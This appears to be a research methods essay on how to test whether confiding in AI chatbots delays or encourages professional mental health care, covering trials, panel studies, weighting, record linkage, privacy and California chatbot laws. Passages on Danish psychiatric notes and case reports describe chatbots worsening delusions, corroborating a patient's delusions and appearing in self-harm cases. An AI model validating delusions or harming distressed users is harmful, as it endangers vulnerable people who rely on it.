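Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in each group. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power).

| Outcome (invented rates) | Control group | AI group | People per group |
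|---|---|---|---|
| Professional contact | 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| Professional contact, encouragement example | 10.0% | 9.4% | 38,000 |
| Professional contact among distressed people | 30% | 27% | 3,550 |
| Psychiatric emergency admission | 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,000 |
| A rarer crisis | 0.05% | 0.04% | 706,000 |

The sample size formula squares the difference between the groups, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. This is why encouragement requires such a large sample. If researchers could control AI use completely, and AI use lowered contact from 10% to 7%, they would need about 1,350 people per group instead of 38,000.

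In an academic trial with 1,000 people in each group, the smallest fall that could be reliably detected in the share of people seeing a professional would be from 10% to about 6.5%. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not rule out a substantial loss of care. Recruiting distressed people helps, because more of them would normally see a professional. Detecting a fall of one-tenth from 30% to 27% takes about a quarter as many people as detecting one from 10% to 9%. Academics could also work with an insurer or health service that already has the records.

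A company with tens of millions of users has enough people for a trial, but it may not know what happens to them. Allcott and colleagues ended up with about 19 participants for every 10,000 people they invited on Facebook. At that rate, recruiting the 76,000 participants in the encouragement example would take about 40 million invitations. A study that didn't ask people to give up an app, as theirs did, would probably recruit more easily.

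Very large trials can also detect differences too small to matter. With 1.4 million people per group, a company could detect a fall from 10.0% to 9.9%. The company should therefore decide in advance how large a change would justify altering the assistant.

Even fairly large trials can miss effects on rare outcomes. Chen and colleagues compared 11,666 visits but could not tell whether the chatbot affected opioid prescriptions, which doctors wrote at fewer than 3% of visits. Trials of AI support are even less likely to detect an effect on suicide attempts, so finding no difference would not show that an assistant is safe.

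### When participants affect one another

The usual calculations are valid only if one person's treatment doesn't change another person's outcome. Competition for appointments can violate this condition. Suppose that 2,000 distressed users share a clinic with 100 free places, and an assistant prompts half of them to ring early. Each half would normally get 50 places, but the prompted users take 60, leaving 40 for the others. The trial finds contact rates of 6% and 4%, so the prompt appears to help, even though the clinic has seen the same number of people and prompting everyone would not increase it.

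To detect spillover, researchers can prompt half the users in some areas and none in others, then compare the unprompted users across the two kinds of area. Chen and colleagues used a similar design with physicians, a third of whom saw no patients with chatbot access. Patients without access had similar outcomes whichever kind of physician they saw, so there was no sign that physicians had changed how they treated everyone. However, patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve of the trial visits to physicians in the chatbot group. A spillover might appear if most patients arrived with AI advice.

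A trial that randomises individuals would also miss any change that depends on friends giving up AI together. When one person gives it up, their friends may still take their own troubles to it. If everyone gave it up, people might get used to confiding in one another again.

### When the model changes during the trial

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of its launch. At that rate, a six-month trial would include two or three updates. Sometimes the model changes within a day, as in Kuta's trial, where ChatGPT switched free users to a smaller model when they reached their message limit.

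If both groups get an update at the same time, the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over different models. The problem is worse when a holdout group keeps an old version while everyone else gets a series of updates, because the trial then measures the combined effect of the updates rather than the effect of each one. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments among the open problems in long experiments.

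Freezing the model for the whole trial would avoid changes partway through, but the results might then describe a model that no longer exists. It is usually better to randomise one behaviour, such as the offer to help book an appointment, while both groups use whatever model is current. The company should record which model handled each conversation and enrol people in both groups throughout the trial. It can then check whether the effect differs between versions, although this will require more participants.

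### What to decide before the trial starts

An assistant's logs contain hundreds of possible outcomes, and some will differ between groups by chance. Preregistration means publishing the main outcome and the analysis before seeing the results. For Instagram, the improvement in emotional state had a p-value of 0.016 when Allcott and colleagues considered it alone. Correcting for 61 outcomes, as their plan required, raised the p-value to 0.139, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

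Analysis plans can change for good reasons. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare final scores after adjusting for starting scores, but their main analysis used every survey wave. They disclosed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates. Publishing a plan lets readers see that there is a change to check.

The plan should also say when the trial can stop early. If researchers test for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced checks and stop as soon as they find one, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. They can prevent this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms often end experiments early when effects are very large, so long-running experiments are not a fair sample.

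A trial of AI support needs separate stopping rules for safety and for clinic visits. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial quickly if crises increase in one group. A fall in clinic visits after one month is weaker grounds for stopping, because it may reflect postponed appointments or recovery. If the trial stops early, researchers should still follow both groups for the full six months, because only then can they tell whether people had postponed appointments or recovered.

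## What can be learned without randomisation?

A trial takes months, and only a company or a health service can randomise some of the changes that matter. Researchers can also study people who have already chosen to confide in an AI, but without a randomised comparison group they have to work out what those people would have done if they hadn't.

### Following the same people

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so unlike a single survey, it can show what came first. A year after the five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of its 149 participants about problematic (compulsive and harmful) use. Participants who had said in 2024 that they used AI at all for company, or to escape from problems, scored about half a point higher for problematic use in 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5.

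That is a sizeable gap, since the average score was 1.62 and only seven people scored above the midpoint. But the researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so some of the people who wanted an escape in 2024 may already have had trouble controlling their use. Emotional use accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for how often people used AI. However, participants reported emotional use, frequency of use and problematic use in the same survey, so their order is unknown.

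The study reports nothing about professional help. Over the year, 25 participants began to report a mental health condition and two stopped reporting one. Some of the 25 may have fallen ill. Others may have finally seen a clinician who diagnosed an existing problem, which would be a good outcome in a study of help-seeking.

Suh and colleagues also compared the people whom the original experiment had assigned to daily emotional conversations with those who had used AI as usual. A year later, the groups did not detectably differ in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The panel had also lost many of the people most likely to need care. Of those who did not return, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

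The longest follow-up of chatbot users so far has no comparison group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults who used Ash, a chatbot trained on mental health transcripts, for up to 12 months. Their average depression score, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell from 15.5 to 10.2 after ten weeks and to 9.4 after a year.

Much of that fall might have happened anyway. In the studies that Roach and colleagues pooled, about half of young people with untreated depression or anxiety recovered within a year. The Ash study admitted only people who scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety, and people who join a study at a bad moment tend to score lower the next time whatever they do. About a quarter of participants were in therapy, and more than a third took psychiatric medication. The researchers included only people who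 completed at least one follow-up, so anyone who tried Ash once and disappeared is missing from the results. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two hold shares in the company or have received a grant from it.

The study is more useful for questions that don't need a comparison group. For example, 35% of participants still used Ash at some point in the second half of the year. The average number of people they felt close to or could depend on rose from 1.85 to 2.60, so they did not generally withdraw from others, although that number might have risen more without Ash. Hull and colleagues treated therapy as a possible predictor of improvement, not as an outcome. If they had reported who was still seeing a therapist at each of the six follow-ups, they would have produced the first year-long record of care among users of a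 generative chatbot.

### Distress as both cause and effect

Adding non-users to a panel brings back confounding by need, and repeated surveys don't remove it. In a panel surveyed in January and March, a person who is distressed in January is more likely to confide in an AI. The conversations may change how distressed she is by March. Her distress in March affects both whether she keeps using the AI and whether she calls a clinician.

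Distress in March therefore affects AI use that month, which is a reason to adjust for it, but it is also a result of AI use in January, which is a reason not to. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a double bind and gives the example of antidepressants. Taking them early in pregnancy affects depression later on, which affects whether a woman keeps taking them.

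An invented example shows how much this matters. Half of 1,000 people confide in an AI in January and, for simplicity, chance alone decides which half. The AI helps some of them, so by March 40% of the January users are severely distressed, compared with 60% of the non-users. In March, 80% of severely distressed people and 20% of the others use an AI, regardless of whether they used one in January. Among the severely distressed, 30% of those who used an AI in March see a professional over the next six months, compared with 40% of those who did not. Among the less distressed, 10% see one, whether or not they used an AI in March.

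Researchers compare people who used an AI both times with people who never did.

| Distress in March | AI both times | AI neither time |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 people, 48 see a professional | 60 people, 24 see a professional |
| Less severe | 60 people, 6 see a professional | 160 people, 16 see a professional |
| Total | 54 of 220 (24.5%) | 40 of 220 (18.2%) |

AI use lowers professional contact by ten percentage points, although it appears from the totals to raise it by six. If all 1,000 people had used an AI both times, 18% would have seen a professional, compared with 28% if nobody had used one. The corresponding shares of people severely distressed in March would have been 40% and 60%.

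The usual remedy is to compare people with the same level of distress in March. This shows a fall of ten points among the severely distressed and no difference among the rest. Half of the 1,000 people are in each category, so the average is a fall of five points. The comparison misses the other five points because it ignores the people whom the AI kept from becoming severely distressed. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* describes the same problem, in which ordinary adjustment blocks the part of an effect that works through the changing confounder.

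Adjusting for later distress can also introduce bias. Suppose some people lost their jobs in February, which made them more distressed and sent them to a GP for a sick note, and the survey didn't ask about jobs. If using AI in January reduced distress, a higher proportion of the users who are still severely distressed in March have probably lost a job, compared with equally distressed non-users. Their job losses lead to more GP visits, which researchers would wrongly attribute to AI. Measuring distress more accurately would not remove this bias. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, point out that special methods are necessary even when researchers have measured every confounder accurately.

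### Weighting people by how unusual their choice was

Inverse probability weighting is the most popular of these methods. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to do what they did, given their distress and AI use up to then, and count people who made an unlikely choice more heavily. For a single decision, *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* gives the weight as 1/p for people who received a treatment and 1/(1 − p) for people who did not, where p is the probability of receiving it. For decisions at several times, researchers multiply the weights:

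W = Π 1 / P(Aₜ | earlier AI use, distress up to time t)

Here Aₜ is whether the person used an AI at time t. In the example, everyone's January choice had a probability of one half. Including this factor would double every weight without changing any percentages, so we leave it out. In March, a severely distressed person who used an AI gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a less distressed person who used one gets 1/0.2 = 5. Among people who did not use one, the severely distressed get a weight of 5 and the less distressed get 1.25.

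| Distress in March | AI both times, weighted | AI neither time, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 people, 60 see a professional | 300 people, 120 see a professional |
| Less severe | 300 people, 30 see a professional | 200 people, 20 see a professional |
| Total | 90 of 500 (18%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Comparing the weighted groups gives the correct fall of ten points. Severely distressed people make up 40% of one group and 60% of the other, the shares that resulted from using and not using an AI in January, respectively. The distress that pushed people towards AI in March no longer distorts the comparison, but the effect still includes the relief that AI brought in January. Part of the fall therefore comes from people feeling better, so researchers should run the same analysis on unmet need.

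The method is the one used to correct for dropout, repeated at each survey, and it has the same weakness. It works only if researchers have measured everything that affects both AI use and professional contact, which *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* calls its key assumption. For example, a husband's advice to stop using the AI and see a doctor could affect both, but few surveys would ask about such advice.

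Every level of distress must also include some people who use AI and some who don't. If 98% of severely distressed people used it, each of the few who did not would count as 50 people, and one unusual person could change the result. Researchers often use stabilised weights, which vary less. *Investigating the causal effect of socioeconomic status on quality of care* gives a formula for these that replaces the 1 in the numerator with the probability of the person's choice given only their earlier choices and their characteristics at the start.

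Quarterly surveys can miss short periods of distress. If a user has a terrible week in February, confides in an AI every night and rings a clinic on the Friday, the January and April surveys may not record the distress that led to both the conversations and the call. Monthly or weekly questions about mood would help more than a longer quarterly questionnaire.

### Copying a trial that nobody ran

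Weighting can't fix a comparison between the wrong people or over the wrong period. To avoid these mistakes, researchers can use target trial emulation, in which they first write down the randomised trial they would have run, then copy each part of it as closely as existing data allow. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* lists the parts, and a plan for support conversations could look like this.

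| Part | The trial | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with at least moderate depression who have not confided in an AI in the past year | Panel members who meet the same conditions |
| Strategies | Start confiding in an AI, or don't | The same, from their answers that month |
| Assignment | Random | Weighting for distress, past care, access to care and other causes of both AI use and contact |
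| Follow-up | Six months from randomisation | Six months from the survey in which they were eligible |
| Outcomes | Unmet need and time to first contact | The same, from linked records and symptom questionnaires |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as randomised | Keep everyone in the group they started in |

One reason to leave out people who already confide in an AI is that long-standing users are the ones who did not leave it for a therapist. *Evaluating the effectiveness of sociotherapy following psychiatric hospitalization*, a plan for emulating a trial with German insurance records, similarly excludes patients who have had sociotherapy in the previous 365 days.

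The last row guards against an easy mistake. If researchers counted people as users only after three months of confiding in an AI, they would leave out those who soon found a therapist and stopped, and the AI would appear to keep people out of care. Errors of this kind are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias caused by the study's design.

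Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* to compare US adults who used generative AI at least several times a week with those who used it less or not at all. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores had changed 0.18 points more favourably than the others', on a scale from 0 to 27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse. In an earlier survey of 20,847 adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes Perlis and colleagues as saying that such findings may have come from confounding.

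They may well be right, but the two results are closer than they appear. The survey found only a modest increase in symptoms, and the emulation's confidence interval is compatible with a modest increase. Only 3,109 of the emulation's 19,099 initial participants returned. It also counted AI use for work, school or personal reasons, so someone who used AI only for programming could count as a frequent user. Its main outcome was symptoms rather than care, so it remains unclear whether AI use affects help-seeking.

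Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulations with the trials they copied. The correlation between their results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 that copied the trial's design most closely. This is encouraging, but 93% of the comparisons concerned drugs, and the review excluded behavioural interventions because they are hard to standardise and measure. Agreement was also worse when effects took time to appear, as changes in help-seeking would. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because no amount of planning reproduces random assignment. In a study of support conversations, a written plan would fix the eligibility rules and dates, but the data would still not record influences such as a husband sending his wife to the doctor.

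### When clinics added a chatbot

Another approach, difference-in-differences, compares places instead of people. It takes the change in places that adopted something and subtracts the change in places that did not. The best example in mental health is a study of Limbic Access, a chatbot on the websites of some NHS Talking Therapies services that helps visitors refer themselves for treatment. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used web forms. The data covered about 129,400 referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The study was first released as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2024. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives the totals.

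| Services | Referrals before | Referrals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | +5,380 |
| Did not | 30,425 | 32,240 | +1,815 |

The difference between the two changes is 3,565 referrals. The published increases are 15% and 6%, but the 15% is the rise as a share of the later total. Calculated the usual way, as a share of the earlier total, it would be 17.5%, so the effect may be slightly larger than published.

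Subtracting the second change from the first is valid only if referrals would have grown equally in both sets of services without the chatbot, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. If the adopting services were already growing faster because their managers were keen to expand, the comparison would wrongly attribute that growth to the chatbot. Habicht and colleagues reply that none of the services adopted it as part of a wider digital programme, and that the rise followed launches on different dates. The simplest check would be whether referrals grew at the same rate in both groups for a year or two beforehand, but their main comparison uses only a single quarter before each launch. The preprint's significance test also treats every referral as independent, although adoption was decided by each service and there were only 14 services on each side. A few large services that grew for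 other reasons could therefore produce a very small p-value.

The increases were largest in some minority groups.

| Group | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |

*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the developers' own account, reports a 29% rise for ethnic minorities as a whole. The preprint had reported a 235% rise for non-binary people, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Part of the pattern could also come from how demographic details were recorded. The chatbot asks for these details, and if it obtained fuller answers than the old forms did, more people would be recorded as non-binary even if no more non-binary people applied.

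The preprint's six authors all had a financial tie to Limbic, five as employees with shares and one as a paid consultant. These ties had limited scope to affect the referral totals, which come from public NHS statistics, but they may have had more influence on the interpretation. The preprint says that about 14,000 additional patients "found their way into treatment", a figure apparently calculated as 9% of the 157,000 people who had referred themselves through the chatbot. But this counts referrals, and not everyone who is referred gets treatment. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that of 1.8 million people referred to Talking Therapies in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first session and fewer than 700,000 a second. At those rates, the 3,565 extra referrals would lead to about 2,400 first sessions and fewer than 1,400 second ones. The researchers found no sign that the share of people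 assessed had fallen, but in an independent commentary, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, Sin (2024) asks what care and outcomes followed.

Sin also doubts one explanation, that the chatbot spared users a conversation with a person. Many users praised it for this, but the web forms in the comparison services spared them that too. Sin suggests that people finished the long list of questions because the chatbot seemed to keep them company while they answered.

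This study is some of the strongest evidence of bridging so far because it counts real referrals. But it provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. People who reach a Talking Therapies website have usually recognised a problem and found a service, so the chatbot only has to help them complete the form. It doesn't offer nightly conversations that could replace the service. Many people who use a general assistant have not thought of seeking help, and the assistant can substitute for care as easily as lead to it. The study does support building a similar referral form into a general assistant for users who have already decided to seek help.

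### Outages, retirements, blocks and age limits

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's access to something for reasons unrelated to their own needs. For example, an afternoon-long outage of an AI assistant affects users whether or not they are distressed. Nobody appears to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that uses such an event to measure the use of mental health services, but several kinds of event could be used this way.

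An outage is the cleanest natural experiment, but also the shortest. A few hours without an assistant will hardly change how many people see a psychiatrist in the following month. It could change how many contact a crisis line that evening, and researchers could compare that number with the number in the same hours of other weeks. If the number didn't change, users might have switched to another assistant.

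When a company retires a model, its users lose it permanently, on a date that does not depend on how any of them feel. However, researchers who studied help-seeking after a retirement would be measuring the effect of losing a familiar confidant rather than the effect of not having one. Suh and colleagues cite research in which disruptions to an AI companion left users feeling distressed and rejected. A rise in clinic visits after a retirement might come from that distress, so it would not show that the model had been keeping people away from clinics.

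A national block lasts longer and affects everyone, including people's friends, so it could reveal effects that a trial of individuals would miss. Researchers would compare changes in care with those in neighbouring countries, which again requires parallel trends. They would also have to estimate how many people got round the block.

Age limits allow a finer comparison. If a law bars people under 18 from using chatbots, people aged 17 years and 11 months should be much like those who have just turned 18, except in their access to chatbots. But many health systems also move patients from child to adult services at 18, which also disrupts care. Researchers could account for this by comparing the change in care use at 18 before and after the law took effect.

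US lawmakers have proposed such a ban. The Cato Institute (2026) argues against it partly on the ground that youth suicide rates did not rise as chatbots spread. A single national trend can't show whether chatbots affected the rate, because nobody knows how it would have changed without them. If states passed bans in different years, researchers could compare states that had a ban with states that did not yet have one.

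Research on school phone bans shows what a study of a chatbot ban might look like. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) compared US states with and without bans, using a survey of children's health up to 2024. The bans had no clear effect on psychological wellbeing or screen time. If they did not reduce screen time, they reveal little about the effects of reducing it, so a study of a chatbot ban should first check whether young people stopped using chatbots. Only three states had data from after their bans. The paper's later version adds data from 2025, when 21 states enforced bans, but still describes its results as preliminary.

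### Checking for hidden bias

All these methods rest on assumptions that researchers can't prove from the data, but they can look for signs that an assumption has failed, for example by measuring an outcome that AI should not affect. A chatbot on a clinic's website should not make GPs refer more patients. If GP referrals had also grown faster in the services that adopted Limbic Access, something else, such as a local campaign, was probably increasing referrals there. Habicht and colleagues repeated their analysis with self-referrals alone to make sure that other kinds of referral did not explain the rise. The change in GP referrals would be a useful separate check, although GP referrals could fall slightly if some patients used the chatbot instead of asking a GP.

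For a general assistant, the best check of this kind uses care that people received before their first conversation, since AI can't have affected it. Suppose that after weighting, new AI users are six percentage points more likely than non-users to see a professional in the following six months. If they were already five points more likely to do so a year earlier, most of the gap has nothing to do with AI. Appointments with an optician could serve a similar purpose, because they partly reflect how readily someone uses health services. Neither check would detect the influence of a job loss in the week of the first conversation, since it wouldn't affect earlier care or optician appointments.

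Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain their result. The bias it creates is roughly the difference in how common it is among users and non-users, multiplied by its effect on professional contact. If 30% of AI users and 10% of non-users had recently lost a job, and losing a job raises the chance of seeing a professional by 20 percentage points, the bias is

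(0.30 − 0.10) × 20 = 4 percentage points

Job losses could then account for all of an apparent effect of three percentage points. They could account for an effect of 15 points only if losing a job raised the chance of seeing a professional by 75 points.

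## Where can data on later care come from, and what do privacy and ethics allow?

To check whether AI users were already seeing professionals more often before their first support conversation, researchers need the date of that conversation, which the AI company has, and the dates of the visits, which a clinic or insurer has. The company can tell that someone wrote about panic attacks every night in March and then stopped, but not whether that person saw a GP in April. The GP's records show the visit but not the chatbot use, unless the patient mentioned it.

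### Linking chats to health records

Record linkage means joining two organisations' data about the same person. With the person's consent, it could work as follows.

Researchers first have to find participants. A notice inside the assistant can reach people soon after a support conversation, but it misses anyone who has already stopped using the assistant, including those who stopped because they found a therapist. Recruiting in a clinic misses people whom an assistant has kept away from care, because everyone there has already reached it.

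Participants answer two separate consent questions, one about their chats and one about their health records. Many people would share the date of an appointment but not what they wrote in a chat. In a randomised test of two versions of an assistant, researchers can use a record of which version each person got, and from what date, instead of the chats.

Next, a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, matches the two sets of data. The company gives it the participants' names and dates of birth, and the third party looks them up in the health system's register. It then tells the company and the health system which study number to attach to each participant's data. The third party never sees the chats or diagnoses, which the researchers see without names.

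The register must cover everyone eligible for care, not just people with visits. Otherwise researchers can't tell a participant who had no visits from one whose name didn't match. If 20% of participants saw a clinician, but matching fails for a random 15% of all participants and researchers count them as having had no visits, the measured rate falls to 17%.

The researchers analyse the data on a secure server that doesn't let them download anything about individuals. Removing names doesn't make a chat anonymous, since a neighbour might recognise someone who writes about their job, their town and their sister's divorce.

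Finally, staff check each result and release only totals. They also have to compare tables with one another. If one table shows that 12 of 41 people saw a psychiatrist, and another shows that 11 did when the group's only 70-year-old is left out, anyone can work out that the 70-year-old saw one. Staff usually withhold results for very small groups for this reason, so the published results may leave out psychiatric emergencies and small minorities.

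The invented figures below show how few people might remain.

| Stage | People left | Who is most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company sends an invitation | 100,000 | People who no longer use the assistant |
| They agree to take part | 5,000 | People in crisis, and people who distrust the company |
| They agree to share both chats and records | 3,000 | People with the most sensitive chats or diagnoses |
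| The third party finds them in the register | 2,500 | People who use a nickname, share an account or have no insurance |
| Their records cover the full six months | 2,200 | People who moved or changed insurer |

With 1,100 people in each of two groups, a trial could reliably detect a fall in professional contact from 30% only if the rate dropped below 25%. These 2,200 people may also be unusually comfortable with technology and doctors, so the effect could be different for everyone else.

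If people consent to linkage before randomisation, the two groups remain comparable. Asking afterwards is riskier because the version people used can affect who agrees. Suppose 20% of users see a clinician whichever version they get. Among the old version's users, 10% agree to linkage, whether or not they have seen a clinician. The new version describes clinicians warmly, and 15% of its users who have seen a clinician agree, compared with 10% of those who haven't. Among those who agree, 27% of the new version's users and 20% of the old version's have seen a clinician, so the new version appears to lead people into care when it has no effect.

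### Chat donation and labels

Users can also export their chat history and give it to researchers, which is known as data donation. The company doesn't have to cooperate or approve the research question. Researchers can use an exported history to date the start of AI support more accurately than they could from the user's memory. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. Her chat log contained thousands of messages going back three months.

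Donors can delete conversations before they export them, though, and the exported file leaves out their conversations with other assistants. It also describes the troubles of friends and partners who never agreed to take part. Software on the donor's own computer could reduce this privacy risk by extracting the dates and topics and uploading only those.

Companies could do the same with automated classifiers, passing on labels such as "support conversation, 3 March" without sharing the text. But many of the conversations flagged by even a good classifier would be about something else, because emotional support is rare. Shi and colleagues cite industry reports that it accounts for roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose models. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 2,700 correctly and 4,850 incorrectly,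 so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Researchers who followed those users would see a much weaker effect than the real one. They need people to check a sample of the labels against the text, so some participants must agree to let a person read their chats.

### What clinical notes can show

Researchers can also search medical notes for mentions of chatbots, which requires no data from the company. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University did this with the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the group searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read every note independently before settling their disagreements.

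| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Any mention of a chatbot | 126 |
| Potentially harmful consequences | 38 |
| of which worsened delusions | 11 |
| of which suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| of which eating disorders | 5 |
| Learning about symptoms, informal talk therapy or company | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

In the Danish data, only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, which is far too few to reflect how many used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health. The share of the Danish patients was probably lower, because those estimates come from the general public and from chatbot users, and the Danish data begin before ChatGPT existed. But even if only 5% of the patients had used a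 chatbot, more than 95% of those users would have had no note mentioning it.

For a case to appear in the search, the patient had to mention the chatbot, the clinician had to think it worth writing down, and the note had to contain one of the search terms. The search would have missed a note that referred only to Gemini or "the AI". Clinicians in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots. In Aquilina's case, the clinicians heard about the chats only because the girl's parents had confiscated her phone. Patients may also admit to using a chatbot without saying what they told it, a gap that *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, calls missing clinical evidence.

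The ratio of 38 harmful cases to 32 constructive ones is a poor measure of the balance of harm and benefit, because psychiatrists are more likely to record a delusion about ChatGPT than a pleasant chat. Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the rise in harmful cases to greater awareness among staff, and the researchers don't claim that chatbots caused the harm. Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. The notes very likely miss most of the patients who were harmed, but they are just as likely to miss most of those who benefited.

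The notes are even less informative about delayed care, since everyone in them had already reached a psychiatric service. If clinicians asked every new patient about AI use and recorded the answer in a fixed field, researchers could look for disengagement from care by comparing later attendance among users and non-users. Differences in need could still confound that comparison. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking patients which models they use, how often, what for and how that use affects their work and relationships.

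### When the company supplies the data

The 28-day ChatGPT trial is the best precedent for access to a company's data. OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from an ethics board, the participants gave informed consent, and OpenAI provided their conversations, more than 300,000 messages in total. One OpenAI model summarised each conversation in a sentence, and a smaller one assigned the summary to a topic. Other automated classifiers looked for 13 behaviours, such as sharing problems or validating feelings, and human annotators checked their accuracy.

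The trial that Shi and colleagues analysed already had consent forms and a record of who its participants were, so researchers could have added a second consent question about access to health records and used those records to see who went on to see a clinician. The records would not have captured conversations with friends.

A company that supplies data can influence the results without changing the data, by deciding which questions researchers may ask, leaving out a product it is worried about, or declining to work again with a team whose findings it disliked. OpenAI's models also produced the labels in the trial, although the human checks make a serious distortion less likely. In the company's favour, the researchers preregistered the study and published the unflattering finding that personal conversations moved people's preferences away from other humans, but we can't tell from one such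 publication how many proposals the company turned down.

With linkage, the health system supplies the records of visits, so the company never holds the outcome data. If an outside body also keeps the list of who got which version, the company can't adjust the result after seeing it. The contract should also let researchers publish without the company's approval. Researchers also need a count of all eligible users so they can tell if any are missing from the data.

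### Danger, comparison groups and consent

Researchers disagree about whether to step in when a participant writes that they are about to harm themselves. Some argue for it because the person could die, and because someone who confides in a study's chatbot may assume that somebody is reading. Others object that a police visit can also do harm, and that people who expect one will say less or refuse to join. Some participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* had already told an AI instead of a professional because they feared what might follow. Stepping in also changes the outcome being measured, since an emergency call is itself contact with care.

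If privacy protections mean that researchers receive only labels and study numbers, months after the chats, they can't step in to help anyone. The consent form should say plainly whether a person will read the chats and how soon. If someone reads them live, I don't think that person should be barred from stepping in. The same rule for stepping in should apply to both groups, and researchers should separately count the contacts that result from it.

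The second dispute is whether a comparison group may go without a safeguard. Those in favour point out that it is unknown whether many safeguards work. Replies tailored to people's objections seemed to help on Koko but not on the Dutch helpline's website. They also argue that giving everyone an untested feature is itself an experiment, but without a control group. Opponents answer that a person in crisis bears the risk of the experiment and gets none of its later benefit. California's companion chatbot law requires a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, so a company could hardly withhold this most basic safeguard from a comparison group there. It could give everyone the referral and randomise additional support, such as help with booking.

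The hardest of these questions is whether product experiments need specific consent. Companies constantly change their assistants without asking users, so requiring consent only for randomised changes would make it easier to release a change to everyone than to test it carefully. It would also limit studies to the few users who agree. But people who accept a company's terms of service have not agreed to take part in research on their mental health, and distressed users may be less able to notice that they are in a study or to refuse. A reasonable compromise is to allow tests of low-risk changes without specific consent, provided there is an independent ethics review and a public notice, but to require specific consent before anyone reads the chats or links them to health records.

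### What California's laws will collect

Laws could require companies to report data they would not volunteer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that general-purpose assistants may qualify. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

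The law doesn't require companies to report what users did next. It limits the report to the listed items and bars personal information, so a company with follow-up figures would have to publish them elsewhere. Even the count of notices will be hard to interpret. Ten thousand notices could mean 10,000 users with one notice each or 500 users with 20 each, and a company could double its total by making its detector more sensitive.

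An earlier version of the bill would have been more useful because it also required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis. The final law still requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it no longer requires them to report the measurements.

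California added a second law in September 2026, after the death of the teenager Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict, because when a threat is credible and imminent, an operator can either notify the parent through a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

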